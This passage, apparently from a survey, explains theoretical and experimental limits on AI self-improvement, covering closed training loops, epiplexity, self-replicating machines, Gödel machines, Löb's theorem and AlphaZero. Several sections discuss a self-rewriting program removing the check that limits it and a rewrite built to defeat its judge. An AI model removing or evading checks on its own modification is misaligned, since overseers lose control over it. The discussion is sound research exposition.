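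Wang and colleagues also measured how much new material each round contained. They trained a small model on the previous round's text and checked how much worse it predicted the new text. The measure reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked, so it was a useful early warning. However, it measures novelty rather than truth, so a round of random text would score highly.

The early gains do not violate the inequality. Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time. Training the model to give the majority answer on its first try would raise its accuracy by 13 percentage points without adding information, because its single answers did not fully use the information it already had. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right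 27% of the time, so the same training would lower its accuracy. The loop can therefore reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, but it cannot identify which of them are false.

### Signals that escape the bound

An outside signal changes the calculation. If S is the signal and Zₜ is the model after t rounds, then according to Li and colleagues the limit for the next round becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

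The last term is the information about the world that the signal adds to what the model already contains. In the coin example, suppose a camera in the other room also identifies the result correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the model's. Together they provide 0.74 bits of information about the result, compared with 0.53 from the model alone. Asking the model again would not produce this gain if it repeated its mistakes.

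Zenil and colleagues point out that real data can also be useless if they only repeat information the model already contains. But a single failed experiment can correct a model even if the model generated all the rest of its training text. Signals can come from sources other than people, and Zenil and colleagues include sensor readings, laboratory results, the measured speed of a program and the output of a proof checker.

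Li and colleagues add that the signal must stay independent of the model. Another AI can act as the judge if its standards are fixed. But if the judge learns from the model it is judging, the two can drift together, leaving the model without an independent signal.

The share of outside data can shrink with each generation without leaving a permanent error, as long as it does not shrink too fast. Zenil and colleagues correct the stronger claim that every generation needs some fixed minimum. In a simple example, each new model blends the old model with accurate outside data. If the outside share is one half in the first round, one third in the second, one quarter in the third and so on, the error falls to a hundredth of its original size after 99 rounds and keeps falling towards zero. If the shares are instead one quarter, one ninth, one sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half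 its original size.

Proof checkers fit this theory less neatly than experiments do. A checker follows fixed rules, so a system that contains those rules could work out every verdict by itself. In terms of mutual information, the verdicts then add nothing. The same is true of the results of self-play. Both papers count such results as outside signals on the grounds that the model's current state does not determine them. But if the system is defined to include both the model and the checker, it is closed and still learns.

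Mahoney had considered this possibility in 2008. A program could set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the two large primes whose product is a given number. Or it could play chess against a modified copy of itself, with only the winner surviving. He doubted that either approach would lead to much improvement. Improvement at chess would stop once the programs had solved the game, and nobody has proved that any of the easily checked problems are hard. He also thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. Factoring is evidence against that last point, since a computer can multiply two primes of a thousand digits each almost instantly, but no known method can recover them from the product on today's computers.

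### What a program can gain by computing

Holding information is different from having access to it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a long list of 0s that contains a single 1. If the list has 1,024 places, it holds 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. Looking at half of the places gives an observer 5.5 of those bits on average, and looking at the rest gives the other 4.5. The list has not changed, and the observer's gain violates no theorem. Similarly, a chess player who knows the rules still has to work out the best move.

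In January 2026 Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that takes this work into account. Imagine sending someone a set of data in as few bits as possible. The message begins with a program that predicts the data, followed by the corrections needed to recover them exactly. A longer program may predict better and so need fewer corrections. The program must also finish within a time limit T. Formally, P* is the program that minimises

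|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that meet the time limit. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E stands for the average. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which is the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can find in them. The average length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, or what looks random to that observer.

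For a million coin tosses, the best program is a single line that gives heads and tails equal chances, so the epiplexity is close to zero, but the corrections take a million bits. For a million alternating digits, the program and the corrections are both tiny. For English text, both are large, because it has a lot of structure and a lot that nobody could predict.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, these quantities can rise when a closed computer runs a program. For example, cryptographers use short programs that stretch a secret key of 256 bits into a million binary digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the digits is at most 256 bits plus the length of the program. But an observer who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of time cannot tell them from coin tosses, so for that observer they contain nearly a million bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, on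 the widely held but unproved assumption that such programs are secure. They also prove that the digits contain almost no structure, so the gain is almost entirely randomness.

One experiment tested whether computation can also create structure, using a row of 64 cells, each black or white. At every step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. A program applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows, and neural networks trained on 100 million fragments of the resulting data to predict the final row from the first. The results for three rules were very different.

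| Rule | New colour of each cell | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's colour | Near-perfect prediction very quickly, with little structure |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's colour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black | Almost nothing |
| 54 | The opposite of its own colour if at least one neighbour is black, otherwise unchanged | Slow, continuing progress, with a lot of structure |

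Rule 15 only shifts the row along and reverses its colours, so there is little to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the result looks random. Under rule 54, small shapes travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network without time to work through all 48 steps can still learn how the shapes behave and predict much of the outcome. None of this knowledge came from outside, since a very short program generated all the data from random starting rows.

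The structure substitutes for computing time. In another test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some networks work out the rows in between. Below a certain amount of computing power, this made the results worse. Above it, the networks suddenly did better and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and could apply it step by step.

Chess works in the same way. A short program could choose moves by searching to the end of the game, but this would take an impossible amount of time. A trained network is very long but chooses a move quickly. So a program such as AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, can fill millions of weights with useful knowledge, even though the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights is hardly greater than that of the short training program and the random numbers it used.

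A learner may even need abilities that the maker of its data never used. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, whom Finzi and colleagues quote, gives the example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name, a model has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards. Finzi and colleagues tested this by applying rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells and hiding some of the starting cells from the network. The program that made the data only had to run the rule forwards, but the network had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it had seen so far. Each additional hidden cell multiplied the training the network needed, which suggests that it learned to try every possible combination and rule out those that did not fit.

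The proofs are weaker than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with ever more structure exist, again assuming secure cryptography, but the guaranteed amount grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. The larger amounts are estimates from training neural networks. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner finds, regardless of whether that structure is useful. In a test on chess games, networks that saw the final position before the moves learned more structure than networks that saw the moves first. After further training, they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

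Together, the theorems limit what a closed system can know about the outside world, but not how skilfully it can use what it already knows. A sealed computer with the rules of chess and a library of mathematics could become a better chess player than its programmer and prove new theorems. It could not discover how a coin landed in the next room, or whether a new drug is safe, unless its initial data already determined the answer. How much its skill could improve depends on its computing time and on whether it can tell a better version of itself from a worse one.

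## Whether a program can describe, judge and rewrite itself

To improve itself, a program needs a description of what it is changing and a way to judge whether the change helps. The description can be complete, even though storing a machine's full description inside the machine would seem to require a description of that description, and so on without end. John von Neumann found a way to avoid this regress in the late 1940s while working on machines that build machines.

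### Machines that build their equals

Machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A car factory is far more complicated than a car, and a lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts. But a cat has kittens as complicated as itself, and over millions of years some organisms have had descendants more complicated than they were.

Von Neumann's explanation was that there is a critical size. In passages that Zhang and colleagues quote, he suggested that a machine with too few parts can make only simpler machines, while one above the critical size can make machines as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". By "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things", or how difficult a machine's tasks are, not how many parts it has. He never defined it precisely, so nobody can calculate the critical size.

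His design for a machine that builds its equal is much more exact. He imagined a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts. In it floats a machine with three units: a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies; a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller. The machine also carries a tape that describes all three units but not the tape itself. It reproduces as follows:

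1. The controller has the copier make two copies of the tape.
2. The constructor follows one copy as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

A self-copying machine uses the same tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as text to copy. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA similarly. They read genes to make proteins, and before dividing they copy all their DNA, regardless of what it encodes.

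The design also allows for growth. If someone adds a fourth unit to the machine and its description to the tape, all later machines inherit it. A random error in that description changes the fourth unit in every descendant, occasionally for the better, while an error in the description of the other three usually leaves a machine that cannot reproduce. If the better machines survive more often, later generations improve. Ashby's chess player also relies on random changes and a test, and here the surroundings supply both. Von Neumann's design therefore shows that a machine need not make something simpler than itself, although copying alone does not produce better machines.

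### A program that has its own text

The same trick works in software, and even in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the instruction itself. A program can do likewise. This one is in Python, a common programming language:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
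```

The first part stores a piece of text under the name s. The final command prints that text, replacing the marker %r with a quoted copy of the text and the doubled percent sign with a single one. The output is identical to the program, so if a machine only has to make its equal, von Neumann's critical size is about forty characters.

The American logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938. Let f be any mechanical procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of another. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which

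φ(e) = φ(f(e))

where φ(e) stands for what program e computes. In other words, e behaves exactly like the program that f makes out of it. Suppose that f turns any text x into a program that prints x. Then e prints its own text. If f turns x into a program that counts the letters in x, then e counts its own letters. If f turns x into a program that runs x for a thousand steps and records what happens, then e records its own first thousand steps. A programmer can therefore write any program as though it already had its own complete text.

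A program on a stored-program computer can read its own instructions, so the design of general-purpose computers does not prevent it from having a complete description of itself. This gives it an advantage over Yampolskiy's squirrel, which has no way to read out its own brain.

But a program that has its own text cannot always predict what it will do. A program that tries to simulate its whole run has to simulate itself simulating its whole run, and so on, and never finishes. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the simulation to a fixed number of steps. The halting problem also limits what a program can work out about its own long-run behaviour, as it does for any other program's.

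### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to describe a program that simulates itself for a limited time, scores the result, and outputs a changed version of its own text, which then runs in its place. They call a program's ability to simulate itself this way introspection, and conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it starts with this design. In systems below this *introspection threshold*, they expect errors to pile up and improvement to level off or reverse.

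They support the conjecture with several theorems, one of which states that such a program can turn itself into any other program through some series of rewrites, and that no part of its code is immune to change. The proof relies on exhaustive search, so it is less impressive than the result sounds. The program accepts every change and works through all possible texts, shortest first, until it has stored the desired one and can switch to it. This would eventually produce a superb chess program, but only after an astronomical number of useless ones. The theorem shows which programs can be reached, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the changes is an improvement.

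Another theorem goes in the opposite direction. If a program can make any chosen change to itself, and nothing outside supplies it with its own text, then it must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it. Ordinary computers do not meet the second condition, because their hardware lets a program read and overwrite its own instructions. The short adding program that changed the instruction in position 1000, for example, contained no description of itself. Zhang and colleagues accept that this hardware access makes the description unnecessary, but they do not consider a system that relies on it fully autonomous.

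The link between self-description and lasting improvement rests on the analogy with von Neumann's machines, and Zhang and colleagues say that their theorems do not guarantee better performance. Natural selection is a difficulty for the analogy, because it produced human intelligence even though no organism along the way could simulate itself. They exclude such cases because the system does not compute the changes itself. The conjecture therefore covers only systems that plan their own improvements and judge them without help.

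Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown a current language model to be above the threshold. The research they review is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some private access to itself. But a study of 21 models found no sign of such access when the models answered questions about language. Other studies found that models' attempts to correct their own reasoning soon stop helping, and can make the answers worse when no outside feedback shows which ones are wrong.

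They also point out that a language model has far more weights than would fit in its input as text, and that a single pass through the network has a fixed number of steps, too few for an open-ended simulation. Writing out its reasoning gives a model more steps, but these steps work on the text and not on the weights.

These limits apply only to the network itself. Its weights are also stored as numbers in a file, and an AI system with permission to run programs could analyse that file without reading it as text. A system also does not need self-knowledge to outperform its maker at a task. AlphaZero's network became superb at chess without any description of its own weights.

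### Why no program can judge every rewrite

Knowing its own text would help a program only if it could tell good changes from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every possible change. Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, which is closely related to the result about the halting problem. The theorem applies to any standard that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs meet and others do not. No program can correctly decide for every program whether it meets such a standard.

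Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how to construct a rewrite that defeats any given judge. Suppose that a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise, and that the current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the judge on its own text, which Kleene's theorem makes available, and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

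- If the judge accepts the replacement, it outputs 0, so the judge has accepted something that is no improvement.
- If the judge rejects the replacement, it outputs 1, so the judge has missed an improvement.

This is the program Contrary in another form. Moser and colleagues also rule out several apparent ways around the problem. A judge that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time in every case doesn't help, because a program could work through all the possible tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would give a perfect judge without any coins. Keeping the judge secret makes the troublesome replacement harder to find, but it still exists. Asking only for one improvement from a list, with no verdict on the rest, also fails, because whatever produces the list can adapt it to the searcher.

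Moser and colleagues exempt a judge that consults a person, because such a judge is not purely a program. This exemption may make little difference, because if human thinking is computable, a program and a person together are equivalent to a larger program, and some replacement defeats that program too.

The theorem rules out only a judge that never accepts a bad change and never rejects a good one, whatever the program. A judge can easily avoid the first mistake by rejecting every change, or the second by accepting every change. A useful judge could avoid accepting bad changes by requiring a proof that each change is good.

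### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside. The proof searcher works from six groups of axioms, which Schmidhuber (2009), *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, sets out more fully.

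| Axioms about | What they specify |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory |
| Rewards and costs | For example, that a certain input adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | What is known about how the world responds to the machine's outputs |
| Uncertainty and text | The usual rules of probability, arithmetic and symbol handling |
| Initial state | The machine's own starting program |
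| Utility | The goal, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

The machine's axioms can include its own program without circularity, for the same reason that a program can print its own code. The machine also receives rewards and other inputs from outside and can record them as new theorems, so it is not a closed system.

The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each of them may also propose a rewrite. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has a proof of one particular statement:

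*expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing with the present program*

It does not have to calculate either quantity. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of a heavily used part of the program and take a few seconds to install. A proof that the rewrite would save more than those few seconds is enough.

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, in the sense that waiting for a better one would not be worthwhile. Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove that the rewrite is more useful than continuing with its present program, which would keep searching for better rewrites. If waiting were worthwhile, the machine could not prove this. The same requirement protects its goal. The machine could replace its utility function with one that promises enormous rewards for nothing, but only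 after proving that this would be useful by its present standard.

However, "best available" is relative to the axioms. If they describe the world wrongly, the machine may correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The search can also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial version gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in 10^34. On a machine that runs a thousand trillion steps a second, that program would take its first step after about 300 billion years. Schmidhuber's theorem that the search is optimal ignores constant factors such as this one. The machine may speed up its own search, but only after it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile.

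Even with unlimited time, the machine would have to skip any improvement that it could not prove to be one. Moser and colleagues show that, with their simple score, there are infinitely many pairs of programs in which the second is better than the first but a given set of axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much without a proof either. But most human engineering, including the work on Tofiks, is done without one.

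### Trusting a successor

Requiring proof causes a further problem when a machine hands over to a successor that will make its own decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013. Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved, from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before switching the successor on, the machine must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

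The natural argument is that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and that whatever T proves is true. The machine cannot use the second half of this argument because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can show its own proofs of a statement to be reliable only if it already proves that statement.

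Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove S.
3. But if T does not prove S, then the assumption that S is false does not contradict T. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
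4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. So the assumption that S is false contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

The machine can therefore approve the successor's action only by proving for itself that the action is safe. It would have to do this in advance for every action, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things its predecessor has not.

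Some rewrites avoid this problem. If a new version provably makes the same chess moves in half the time, the proof only has to compare two calculations, and nobody has to trust the new version's judgement. A machine can also approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. If it starts with basic arithmetic plus 100 axioms, each stating that everything provable from the earlier ones is true, it can approve a successor with the first 99, which can approve one with the first 98. The successors may well be faster and more capable in practice, but their logic gets weaker each time, so the chain of successors eventually ends.

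*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the successor only as an assistant that finds proofs, while the original machine decides what to do with them. This keeps much of the benefit, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. The drawback is that the part of the machine that checks and acts never changes.

Other proposals do not require certainty. The agents in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) do not always know whether they know something, and they hold beliefs on strong evidence, so Löb's theorem cannot be derived in their logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a system that weighs arguments and gives an estimate instead of a proof. Such a system could plausibly trust itself, but it would have to withdraw a conclusion if it encountered a better argument. For example,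 it might estimate that the standard axioms of mathematics are almost certainly consistent, then revise that estimate if it saw a contradiction.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with expected utility. Their agent chooses the actions it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. This is because every plan that involves self-modification has an alternative with the same outward behaviour and no modification. But this agent has already decided everything, so it never has to trust a successor that works out something new.

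A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, and its expectations about its other decisions can lead it to a worse result. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too, although two greens would pay more. Their theorem for this kind of agent assumes that such failures do not happen, an assumption they call unjustifiable. They present all these results as sketches.

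The theorems of Demski and colleagues give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself. This is useful for keeping its goals stable, but a machine needs a reason to change if it is to become smarter, and the theorems don't address that kind of improvement. Löb's theorem prevents a machine from being certain about its successor, but people act without such certainty whenever they take advice from someone who knows more than they do.

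### Testing instead of proving

These theorems rule out a general method of proving in advance which rewrites are improvements. A program can still try a rewrite and measure the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, does this by testing its changes on programming tasks.

Moser and colleagues prove that testing works reliably within fixed limits. The judge considers a fixed number of replacements, with fixed time limits for producing and running each one. It can therefore try them all, and will find one that scores better within the time limit if there is one. A replacement that runs the judge inside itself can defeat a general judge, but here it has to wait while the judge tests all the candidates, so it exceeds the time limit and scores 0.

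However, the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how this can mislead. In their example, the first program solves all ten tasks correctly but slightly exceeds the limit on each. Each new version solves one task faster but no longer solves another.

| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 |
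| After 1 change | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 5 |

The judge correctly finds an improvement each time and nobody tries to cheat, yet the final version can do only half of what the original could. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting now and then with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

A test can also mislead because it contains too few examples. Suppose a program has to learn which positions on a line are "yes" and which are "no" from 20 labelled points. It draws a curve and answers "yes" wherever the curve is above zero. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so it can fit only simple patterns. A polynomial of degree 19 can cross zero 19 times, which is enough to fit any labels on 20 points. Even if the labels came from coin tosses, it would get all 20 right, but it would do no better than chance on new points.

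The VC dimension measures the capacity of a family of rules. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials on a line, it is the degree plus one. If a program changes itself to fit its examples better, that goal favors raising the degree again and again, because a higher degree never fits worse.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call a task learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best available rule with high probability, whatever the source of the examples. They prove that a task stays learnable if and only if the set of all rules the program could ever reach by changing itself has finite capacity. A program can therefore make a learnable task unlearnable through a series of changes that each look like progress.

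This is a worst-case result. In general, a program with unlimited capacity loses the guarantee that it will do well on new examples, but it may still do well. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, large neural networks often do, even though they have enough capacity to memorise huge amounts of data. Their proof that self-improvement will actually run into trouble also assumes a program that values extra capacity for its own sake.

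They propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. Capacity must stay under a cap fixed before anyone looks at the test data, and the new version must beat the old one on separate test examples by more than chance could explain. Suppose that, under the cap, chance can shift any version's test score by at most 2 percentage points. The new version could then score up to 4 points higher than the old one without being any better. If the program accepts only changes that gain at least 5 points, each accepted change improves its true accuracy by at least 1 point.

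The program must not be able to relax these conditions, or it may remove the check that limits it. Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson from their theorem that no part of a self-rewriting program is immune to change. A rule that has to stay in force must be protected outside the program, for example by keeping it on a separate computer that the program cannot write to.

The two conditions also limit how far the program can improve. If it starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule under the cap has an error rate of 10%, and each accepted change lowers the error rate by at least 1 percentage point, it can make at most 20 changes. Going further may require a higher cap, but that makes a bad change more likely to test well by chance. Doubling the capacity while keeping the same margin takes roughly twice as many test examples, so under this guarantee a program that keeps raising its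 cap also needs more and more data.

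## Experiments in which a learner is compared with its designer or teacher

For more than sixty years, researchers have also tested learning programs by comparing them with the people or programs that taught them, mostly in games, where the score shows which is stronger.

### A checkers program and its author

Ashby argued in 1952 that a machine could outplay its designer by keeping whatever won. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that his program played checkers better than he did after 8 to 10 hours of play on an IBM 704 computer.

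The program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and scored the positions it reached. The score was a sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁ × (first term) + w₂ × (second term) + ...

Each term measured a feature of the position, such as control of the centre, and its weight w determined how much it counted. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He fixed the piece-advantage term himself. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to give its pieces away more and more effectively.

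Nobody marked the program's moves, so Samuel used the look-ahead to correct its weights. Suppose the program scores a position at 5, and one move later a search several moves deep gives 9. The first score was probably too low, so the terms that counted in favour of the position should have had more weight, and those that counted against it less. Repeated corrections made the quick score resemble the result of a longer search. If a term kept proving uninformative, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and tried the next one.

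Samuel also had two versions of his program play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had failed to win several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from settings that had stopped improving. The first test consisted of 28 games. The program played extremely poorly at first, but by about the twentieth game fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable, and by the end it was a better-than-average player. It still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

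Another version remembered positions and their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a position it had already scored by looking three moves further, it in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played the opening very well, but Samuel rated it only a better-than-average novice.

The weight-adjusting version improved quickly and then levelled off. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, blamed the list of terms, which people had written and the program could not extend. The experts he consulted knew far more about checkers than they could put into words. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail and drew one hurried game across the board.

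The programmer was easy to beat, since by his own account he was "not a very good checker player". The program outperformed him but remained well below the best players. Lovelace's objection fails for the weights but partly holds for the terms, because the program could only weigh features that people had thought of measuring.

### Learning from the rules alone

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with the rules of a game, a neural network with random weights and a search procedure. Its designers gave it no human games to learn from and no advice about strategy.

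The network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability p for each move, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

1. In each position, the program tries out continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has not yet tried much.
2. It records the share of tries that went to each move, π, and uses these shares to choose its move.
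3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

In symbols, it minimises (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty for large weights.

For example, the network might give a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 10%. The search then finds that the capture loses a piece, and it spends 70% of its tries on the quiet move. Training raises the probability the network gives the quiet move, so the next search wastes less time on bad moves and produces better moves for the network to learn from. Samuel's program also used look-ahead to correct its quick evaluations, but AlphaZero's network could form its own features.

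Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three games, including shogi (Japanese chess). Each network then played 100 games against a leading program, with one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training. During those hours, 5,000 specialised chips produced practice games, for a total of about 20,000 chip-hours.

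AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero therefore won by judging positions better, as Ashby had required of his machine, although it did much more calculation on each one. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the exact score is a poor measure of how the two methods compare.

The hardware hardly matters when comparing AlphaZero with its makers. Stockfish, a champion chess program, used features that people had designed and refined for years, and programs of its type had been stronger than any human player since about 1997. AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, its own programmers and all other human players.

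During training, AlphaZero also found for itself the 12 openings most popular among human players. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network, even though it had never seen a human game. Such concepts are the kind of structure that epiplexity measures.

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. "General" here means that one method mastered three board games, though the chess network could not play Go.

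### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

A program can beat people by calculating more than they do or by using knowledge they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero. They searched the network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it carried information missing from human games and a second network could learn the corresponding idea from examples. They then made puzzles from positions in which each idea mattered.

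Four grandmasters took part, including three with ratings above 2700, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for that set, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The scores below are converted from percentages into numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each set | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
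|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 7 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before practising with AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 in a second set afterwards. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The fourth player's gain was a single puzzle, the second set may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. In addition, an answer counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

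The grandmasters' comments help to explain the scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king less protected, so in one line of play White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster had missed the idea but called it clever when he saw it and explained why it worked.

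AlphaZero's advantage over people therefore probably came partly from knowledge, some of which people could learn. Someone who builds a machine that outperforms them may be able to close part of the gap by studying the machine.

### Copying players and beating them

AlphaZero learned from the results of games, whereas a language model begins by imitating people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess games from Lichess to test whether an imitator can be better than the people it imitates. From about a billion games played in 2023, they made three training sets, limited to players with ratings of up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at reduced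 strength.

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's best result | Better than every player it copied? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | Did not pass 1500 | No |

The first two models beat their sources only if they favored the most likely moves. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the other 60% make different mistakes. A model that reproduces these proportions also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most likely move finds it every time, as long as no single mistake is more common than the best move. Engineers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At 1, the model reproduces the proportions it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely option.

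Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where all the experts contribute equally to every kind of position, a faithful imitator scores the average of those experts, so it cannot beat the best of them. A low temperature makes it possible to beat the best expert because it works like a majority vote.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the advisers who cast it. If three advisers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 advisers, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time, however many advisers there are.

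Weak chess players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature of the model with the 1000 cap raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, with much larger gains in a small share of positions. The model also played the move Stockfish ranked best 30% of the time instead of 23%.

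To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. Voting removes slips but cannot supply knowledge that most voters lack. In positions common enough to compare, players in the sets with higher rating caps also varied less in their moves, so voting had less to correct.

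They add that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The models outperformed each of the players they copied, but those players might have done just as well by voting on every move.

### Three ways to outperform one's sources

Voting is one way an imitator can outperform the people it copies. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two others and test all three. They gave simulated writers different parts of a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, then trained language models on what the writers produced.

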